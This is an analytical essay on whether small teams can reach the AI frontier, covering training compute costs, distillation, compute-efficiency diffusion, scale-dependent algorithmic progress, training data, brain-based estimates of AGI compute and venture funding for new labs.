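Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai used slightly less for their models at the time. About 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could train Kimi K2.5 in a hundred days. One RTX 5090 gaming card, also at 40 percent, would need about 2,200 years. Kimi K2.5 took twelve times as much computation as Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet.

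Matching an earlier leading model costs far less than building it first. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Grok 4 took nearly 90 times as much compute. Renting 1,700 H100s for a hundred days costs about $4 million if each chip rents for $1 an hour, and proportionally more at higher prices. A funded start-up could pay that, but it covers only the final training run. A lab also pays for experiments, failed runs, data, and people who know how to do all this.

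Models small enough for a gaming card also come mostly from big companies. Epoch AI's 2025 list of the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 consists largely of models from Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, LG, Tencent, Xiaomi and OpenAI. It found these models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 correctly answered 74 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science problems, in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75 percent. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

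### Distillation

Distillation is one reason followers get so much from so little compute. A developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, throws away the answers that look wrong, and fine-tunes its own "student" model on the rest. Because the student learns from worked solutions, its developer doesn't have to find a way to make a model that solves the problems, as the teacher's developer did. A developer who has the teacher's weights can do better by training the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the single token the teacher picks.

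Training a model on a stronger model's output can improve it a lot. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights scores 47 percent on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on the output of its much larger R1, and the result scored 62 percent. Also in January 2025, researchers from Stanford and three other organizations reached about 60 percent with s1-32B, a Qwen model they trained on only a thousand worked solutions from a Google model. A small team achieved this on a small budget, but it relied on models that Alibaba and Google had already trained.

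Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Lambert thinks it probably accounts for a large part, but expects it to matter less as labs use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mostly from its own attempts at problems. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a later forecast from Lambert's newsletter, suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in one area by running reinforcement learning on feedback from their users. A follower with few users would have trouble copying that. Cloutier and colleagues are more confident in imitation. In their account, when a frontier lab makes an advance, its rivals work out what it did and close the gap, and distillation speeds this up.

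Distillation also depends on frontier labs selling access to their best models. A lab that used its strongest model only internally would make it harder to copy, because followers couldn't query it, but the lab would also give up the income that pays for its next model.

### If the releases stopped

If every large developer stopped publishing weights, whether by choice or by law, small teams could still fine-tune the models they had already downloaded. They could also distill from closed models for as long as the labs sold access. But distillation needs a good student model to start with, and the last released models would become increasingly outdated.

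After that, a small team would have to train its own model. Renting a hundred H100s for a hundred days provides about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a seventeenth of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. On the cautious assumption that cheaper chips and better methods together make a fixed budget go four times as far each year, a team starting from Moonshot's methods of January 2026 would need about two years before it could afford to train a model as good. That would be about two and a half years after closed models first reached that level. Because Moonshot made the weights public, the same team could get Kimi K2.5 for free on the day it was released.

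This estimate is rough. Faster progress in methods would shorten the wait, but the estimate also assumes that the team knows everything Moonshot knew and keeps learning of new improvements, which is doubtful if large developers have stopped publishing. The short lags reflect what small teams can get from larger developers, so they are poor evidence of what small teams could make on their own.

### Why capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead

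In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how the same progress can help both leaders and followers. Training gets cheaper as improved chips provide more computation per dollar and better methods get more out of each computation. They call these two gains together compute efficiency. When it rises, any given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Any given budget also buys better performance than before (the performance effect).

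The access effect can be very large. Training a model to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

To use made-up numbers, suppose compute efficiency rises tenfold every two years and some capability costs $1 billion to train today. A frontier lab spends $1 billion on each model, a start-up $10 million and a small team $100,000.

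| Year | Cost of training the capability | Who can afford it | What the lab's $1 billion would have cost in year 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 billion | the lab | $1 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | the lab and the start-up | $100 billion |
| 8 | $100,000 | all three | $10 trillion |

The small team gets the capability after eight years. By then the lab is training models that would have cost $10 trillion at the start, and it can still afford 10,000 times as much computation as the team.

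Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first and that others will reach it later. Until then, a government can watch a few companies, and those companies can use their better models to prepare defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This works badly where attack is much easier than defense, which may be true of biology. Some dangerous capabilities may also not require large spending. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialized biological models could help someone design a weapon, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's early protein-structure model, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could perform in two weeks.

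Their simple picture leaves out several factors, which they then add. Leaders raise their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens their lead. They also keep methods secret. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Followers do catch up where performance has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. And if a lab releases a model's weights, the small team gets the capability at once instead of in year 8, as in the table.

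The effect on access is even stronger for running models. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell faster than that average, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These are the costs of using an already trained model, and training costs may not fall at the same rate.

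### The argument that the gap will close

In the illustration above, the lab's budget stays 10,000 times as large as the team's, but that ratio doesn't determine how much better the lab's models are. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even an exponentially growing budget will eventually buy almost no advantage over "meek" models, meaning those trained or run on a small budget.

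They measure performance by loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, averaged over the text, so lower is better. Earlier experiments found that loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as

*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

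The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The first term is the avoidable loss, which shrinks by about 10 percent each time compute doubles.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, which buys about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so the same money goes about 3.9 times as far each year. One keeps its budget at $1,000, while the other raises its budget about 3.6-fold a year, in line with the growth of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022. Putting these figures into the equation gives the following.

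| Year | Leader's budget | Avoidable loss, $1,000 model | Avoidable loss, leader's model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

At first the leader pulls away because its compute grows much faster. But it soon has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the other developer still has plenty and keeps removing it at the same rate. The gap is widest after

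*t* = ln[ln(*g<sub>h</sub> g<sub>a</sub> g<sub>i</sub>*) / ln(*g<sub>h</sub> g<sub>a</sub>*)] / (0.155 × ln *g<sub>i</sub>*)

years, where *g<sub>h</sub>*, *g<sub>a</sub>* and *g<sub>i</sub>* are the yearly growth factors for hardware, methods and the leader's budget. This comes to about 3.3 years. At that point the leader's model gives the right token about 22 percent more probability than the cheap one does, on a geometric average. After ten years the difference is 9 percent, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much.

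Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was enough to train a leading model in 2017, which is year 0. Starting instead from GPT-2's budget, which they put at $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, moves the widest gap to the early or mid-2020s. The date is also sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap keeps widening for about ten years.

They expect people who only want to run models to catch up sooner. On their assumptions, the effective size of the model that a fixed sum can run grows ninefold a year. Training compute rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so someone who can afford to run a model ten times as large benefits from about a hundred times as much training compute. This assumes that somebody trains the larger model and lets others have it.

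Their evidence from real models is mixed. For people who use models, the gap narrowed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the best models priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens drew close to the best models at any price. They also looked at open models of a fixed size, as a crude stand-in for a fixed training budget. There the gap looked flat or even widening, and they call the data inconclusive. Convergence is therefore still a prediction for a small team that wants to train its own model.

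It rests on the strong assumptions that both developers train on the same kind of text, can use new methods as soon as anyone invents them, and need to pay only for compute. It also assumes that the equation holds far beyond the models that researchers fitted it to. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the equation applies to reinforcement learning or to training on model-generated data, because both can teach skills that are rare or absent in human text. Labs now depend heavily on both methods.

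### Which gaps close

Two models with similar loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Only a tiny share of text involves arithmetic, for instance, so a model that can't add may predict text almost as well as one that can.

The same three researchers and two others at MIT took up this problem in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between a leader and a follower shrinks to nothing over time, even though the leader's compute keeps growing exponentially faster, and "mighty" otherwise. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers it. Both developers then approach the same ceiling, which the leader can't exceed. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A millionfold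 increase in compute, from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, raises this double logarithm only from 3.83 to 4.09.

So the result about loss follows largely from the choice of loss as the measure. A benchmark with a top score of 100 percent gives the same result for the same reason. But models that converge on one measure can diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. The two models' error rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point, but the second model can handle tasks ten times as long.

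METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure of the second kind. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose a leader's time horizon doubles every four months and a follower is always eight months behind. When the leader's model can do eight-hour tasks, the follower's can do two-hour tasks. Eight months later, the leader's can do 32-hour tasks and the follower's can do eight-hour tasks. The lag is still eight months, but the difference in task length has grown from 6 hours to 24.

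The kind of measure that matters depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm from some capabilities comes once a model is good enough to, for example, guide a beginner through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Further improvement adds less, and the level needed eventually reaches people with small budgets. This has partly happened with hacking, where a skilled attacker can already do damage with an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test, published in October 2026, in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

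In a contest, a capable system still loses to a better one. Any smartphone can beat the world chess champion, but it would lose to a stronger chess program on a bigger computer. Lawyers, traders and companies bidding for the same contract also compete directly, and a slight edge can let one of them take all the gains. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even when their models are only marginally better. There is also no obvious limit to how fast an attack can be or how many targets it can hit at once, so attackers and defenders with more compute may keep an advantage.

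Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leading labs are ahead a "governance window", during which rules can target a few companies. They think limits on compute alone won't be enough after it ends. But where relative strength matters most, a few labs could stay ahead for a long time without legal protection.

### When AI speeds up the leader's own research

The convergence argument assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, which is less likely if a lab's own models help it invent methods that it keeps secret. METR examined this using Anthropic's internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the following month. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI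 helping with the research.

In the loss equation, private progress in methods has the same effect as a faster-growing budget. If the leader's methods improved 7.8-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, and the $1,000 developer got none of the extra progress, the widest gap would grow from 0.20 to 0.30. After ten years, though, the gap would be 0.10, barely more than the 0.09 in the table, because the leader's loss cannot fall below the floor. On a measure with no ceiling, such as the time horizon, the same private speed-up would keep widening the gap.

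On public indexes, follower labs were about three months behind the leaders in early December 2026. That lag was no longer than the average before October 2025, which suggests that followers have sped up too. They may have done so by distilling from the faster-improving models, by using AI in their own research, or both. But if the frontier now moves twice as fast, three months covers as much progress as six months used to, so the difference in capability can grow even if the lag stays the same.

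The public indexes also leave out models that labs use only internally, which would be the first to speed up a lab's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. If the company is right, it has useful knowledge that its followers still lack.

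## Can a small team invent better methods from published research?

Most AI research is free to read, much of it on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. A small team can copy any method it finds there. But larger developers read the same papers, so to overtake them the team would have to find something they had missed, which usually takes experiments. How much published research helps a small team therefore depends partly on how much compute it takes to add to that research.

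### What the known methods cost to find

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. All 36 innovations concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

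The table gives six of his estimates. The last column shows how long one RTX 5090 gaming card would take to do the same amount of arithmetic at 40 percent of its top speed.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original experiments | Time on one RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | the basic design of nearly all current language models | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 6 days |
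| FlashAttention (2022) | does the same arithmetic with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 3 months |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | reduces the memory needed to run a model | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 9 months |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | divide compute between a bigger model and more text | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 40 years |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | reduces the memory needed for long texts | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 59 years |
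| Multi-token prediction (2024) | trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 145 years |

Barnett then calculated how many of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a government had capped researchers' compute. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation. Most of these nine are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers can check that the answer stays the same without training a whole model.

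By this measure, small teams are well equipped. A hundred H100s rented for a hundred days could do enough arithmetic to repeat the published experiments behind all but one of the 36 methods. The team would need more chips at once for three methods of spreading training across a cluster, which their inventors tested on the equivalent of 350 to 480 H100s.

Rotary position embedding is a real example. Nearly every current language model uses it or a variant of it to keep track of word order. Zhuiyi, a little-known Chinese company, developed it, and Barnett estimates that the original experiments used about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Still, he attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and only seven to academia.

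The experiments are also getting bigger. The compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding nine innovations that needed almost none. Computation per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical successful innovation roughly doubles annually. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $700,000 for every dollar charged per chip-hour, which a funded start-up could pay more easily than a small team.

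Barnett gives several reasons to think that developing these methods took more compute than he estimates. Papers leave out most failed experiments. They often introduce an idea on small models, and someone else later uses much more compute to test whether it still helps in a large one. His sample also omits methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept secret, as well as reinforcement learning and other methods used after pretraining. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it, so they might have made the same discoveries with less.

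Hindsight also matters, because these 36 ideas are the ones that two large developers picked out of a vast literature. Many teams could have afforded the Transformer paper's experiments in 2017, but they didn't know to run them.

### Why the same idea is worth more to a large lab

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods were responsible. They trained small Transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

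Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from separate changes to language models didn't multiply. The changes they tested included the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a leading earlier design, to Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but they got only 7.9-fold when they made all the changes at once. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for better data and other things they hadn't tested, the total was under 100-fold.

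To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. In both designs, loss *L* fell with compute *C* roughly as

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove and *A* is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer is therefore proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between the two grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large.

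Gundlach and colleagues call an innovation like this scale-dependent. A scale-invariant innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every size. Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 seem to be scale-invariant, because a Transformer without them had nearly the same exponent, 0.089.

They identify one other scale-dependent change. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger and relatively little to train it on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the modest amounts of compute that Kaplan's team tested, but Kaplan's becomes more wasteful as compute grows.

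Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold efficiency gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on the amount of compute, and they account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold.

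A small team therefore benefits less from a paper than a large lab does. By the arithmetic above, a developer with a thousandth of the compute gets about a fifteenth of the benefit from switching to Transformers. This also weakens the prediction that cheap models will eventually match expensive ones, which relied on new methods helping developers equally at every budget.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and all the final runs took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds the case for scale-dependence fairly persuasive but objects that the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss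 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, their total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

Later evidence also suggests that some methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token, with a flat twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains, of sevenfold and 20-fold, which kept growing with compute. DeepSeek-V3 used such a design. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, compared with 30.8 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used better methods to get around a shortage of chips. But the innovations that helped it most work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How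 fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, so a team with eight chips would get less from them.

### Finding an idea and recognizing its value

Both studies can be right, because Barnett measured how much compute it took to find a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a method helps at different compute budgets. The Transformer was one of the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to find, and it was by far the most valuable on Gundlach and colleagues' list. A small team could have invented it and would have noticed that it was good, because it beat LSTMs severalfold even in tiny experiments. Larger developers would then have gained more from it than the inventors.

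The Chinchilla rule would have been much harder for a small team to find, because it makes little difference at small scale and DeepMind's experiments took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some innovations might even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case nobody without a big cluster would have a reason to pursue them.

The two papers disagree about what limiting compute would achieve. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow the invention of new methods dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think that a limit on scaling might slow progress substantially, because much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as compute increases. Neither study observed researchers who were short of compute.

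The optimizer Muon shows how small and large teams can each contribute. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a model's weights. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon in 2024 while competing to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s, which a small team can rent. Moonshot then added a fix for instability that appeared at larger scale and used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model the inventors couldn't have trained themselves. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, estimates Muon's gain at about twofold.

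### How fast a small budget improves

If much of the measured progress appears only at large scale, progress on a small fixed budget is slower than the usual estimate of about threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026) tested this more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on many combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, they found an overall improvement of 1.57-fold a year.

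Estimates based on finished models are much higher. Ho's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only the compute needed to match an existing capability. Its final estimate is about 20-fold a year, lower than the 60-fold in its title.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
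| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han, at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | pretraining methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the growing budgets of notable models | pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | all training | 10-fold (80 percent range 2 to 50) |
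| MIRI | matching a capability already reached | 20-fold (80 percent range 2 to 200) |

After six years of progress at threefold a year, one gaming card would need two months to train a model that matches GPT-3, compared with eight years if progress were 1.57-fold a year.

Part of the spread probably comes from distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A team can use distillation to match an existing model but not to get ahead of everyone, because it would then have no teacher to copy. Ho isn't convinced that distillation explains the whole spread, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. The lower estimates also leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains.

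### What papers leave out

Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made their small models 12 times as efficient, while better training recipes made them 3.7 times as efficient. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

Small teams can use the text collections that Patel and Han used, which are public, but these are mostly selections from the same scrape of the web. Frontier labs also pay for data that isn't publicly available, such as solutions written by experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A paper can describe such data without giving readers access to it. Patel and Han caution that careful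 selection of text probably matters less for large models, which can learn from almost anything.

Papers also omit much of the practical knowledge needed to make a big training run work. The commenter who estimated Muon's gain compared Gopher, a model family that DeepMind trained by 2021, with two public families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher reached the same scores on the HellaSwag benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had followed Kaplan's inferior rule. Nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Byrnes suspects that DeepMind simply had better data. Whatever the reason, the later teams had two more years of published research to draw on and still hadn't caught up on this benchmark.

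The frontier labs still publish research, though how much is hard to measure. *Safety blogs*, a count on a personal website, found 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index from 2023 to 2025, 86 posts from Anthropic since 2021 and 59 from OpenAI since 2016. But the labs choose what to write about. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of five leading companies and six universities, drawing on 9,439 papers on generative AI. It found that the companies' work on safety and reliability increasingly concentrated on what happens before a model's release.

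The labs now say much less about how they build their best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five academic conferences up to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author had fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, though the papers that companies did present documented their methods better than before. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, was trying to get academics to publish more openly in response to frontier companies releasing less research.

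This evidence suggests that a small team now learns more about training large models from follower labs than from frontier labs, though it doesn't show how many useful methods the labs have kept secret. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and published them. If the follower labs became secretive too, small teams would still have the old papers but would learn little about newer methods.

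### The case for a method that needs no cluster

The evidence so far concerns large language models (LLMs) and gradual improvements to them. A small team would be in a much stronger position if somebody found a way to build advanced AI with very little compute. Yudkowsky and others used to expect something like this, often summed up as a "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes (2025) still does, and *Foom & Doom 1* gives the most detailed recent defense of the idea.

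Byrnes thinks that LLMs will never become AGI, by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. The human brain's algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design fits in the genome. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one general learning algorithm. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and guesses that it will take another 5 to 25 years.

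His guess about hardware matters most for small teams. He expects one gaming card to be enough to run AGI that thinks at human speed, and to train it from scratch. He estimates that the training would take a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which ten H100s could perform in about two months.

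He also expects that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. Governments would gain little from watching large data centers, because the dangerous work would consist of researchers testing toy models and posting the results on arXiv and GitHub, a site for sharing code.

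Byrnes doesn't defend the hardware guess in this essay, but other work makes it more plausible. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the neuroscience for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what the human brain does. He thought it unlikely that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. One H100, or about five RTX 5090s, reaches the lower figure. If 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, many people already own the hardware to run something as capable as a brain. But Carlsmith stressed that the right software might be very hard to create.

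Learning takes longer. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 years. That is 0.2 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4, and a hundred H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform that many in nine months. A small team could conceivably afford this. A single gaming card would need about 360 years. Byrnes's figure is another 50 times lower.

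### Replies to the brain argument

Counting arithmetic operations may be the wrong way to compare the brain with GPUs. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also estimates that a human's 30-year "training run" takes between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but adds that the brain moves about as many bytes in and out of memory as it performs operations. GPUs are 100 to 1,000 times worse at moving data than at arithmetic. At the middle of that FLOP range, the brain would move about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes per second, as much as 300 H100s can. The essay predicts that AGI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4 did, a thousand times more than Byrnes expects.

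People may also be less efficient learners than they appear. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, far less than self-driving software needs, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of what amounts to pretraining. Byrnes accepts this about driving but argues that people can do things that no current AI can, however long it trains.

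A commenter on Byrnes's essay grants that a new kind of AI might appear but doubts that it would appear first in a basement. The commenter argues that any new method will have an inefficient early version, which might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, and that developers with big clusters would be the first to get useful results from it. Those developers could also combine it with LLMs or train it on human examples. The commenter expects somebody with a large cluster to have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

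A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick development. According to the reply, a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern LLMs, but it still took years of work to make them this good. Go-playing programs took many years to get from amateur to champion level. Byrnes answers that the transition would be slow only if some obstacle took a long time to remove, and he can't think of one. He says that once researchers understand the brain in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them with the details.

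Some small systems do surprisingly well. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights. It drafts an answer to a puzzle, then runs the same two-layer network repeatedly to improve the draft. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. That beat DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are more than 10,000 times as large. It also solved 87 percent of a set of very hard sudokus and 85 percent of a set of large mazes.

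This model is an example of a clever idea developed on a tiny budget, but it is extremely narrow. Each kind of puzzle needs its own trained network, which turns one grid into another and can't read a sentence. Large models have since scored far higher on both ARC tests. The result shows that a big LLM is a wasteful way to solve grid puzzles, but it provides little evidence about whether a small network could learn everything else that an LLM knows.

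Other ideas are still proposals. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern suggests training neural networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. The networks would be extremely large relative to their data, and training would adjust them in much bigger steps than usual. Gwern thinks this might reproduce people's ability to generalize from little experience, and also save compute.

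One objection to Byrnes is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found the better algorithm by now. He answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize, though its proof might turn out to be simple. Anthropic's Claude has since proved the hypothesis. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an account in which an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model.

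The proof supports Byrnes's view that experts can overlook a solution for a very long time. But he also predicted that LLMs would remain research aids, like code editors and search engines, and would never work as autonomous researchers. That prediction now looks doubtful, at least where a computer or an expert can check the answer. METR cautions that when a prompt is simple, it can be easy to overlook the expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem and verifying the result.

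If LLMs can find new learning algorithms, a small team can rent some to do the search. A frontier lab can run many more, including models it hasn't released, and has the clusters to test the algorithms they find.

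## Does venture capital let newcomers reach the frontier?

Newcomers can have large clusters too if investors pay for them, and investors have been eager to. They have put $94.3 billion into 119 new AI labs since 2024, according to a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, reproduced in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Most of the labs have no revenue. Rosenberg and Kotite's *The Rise of the NeoLab* puts the total at more than $40 billion. The totals may differ because Rosenberg and Kotite count frontier labs led by researchers, while Leonis also counts companies in fields such as robotics.

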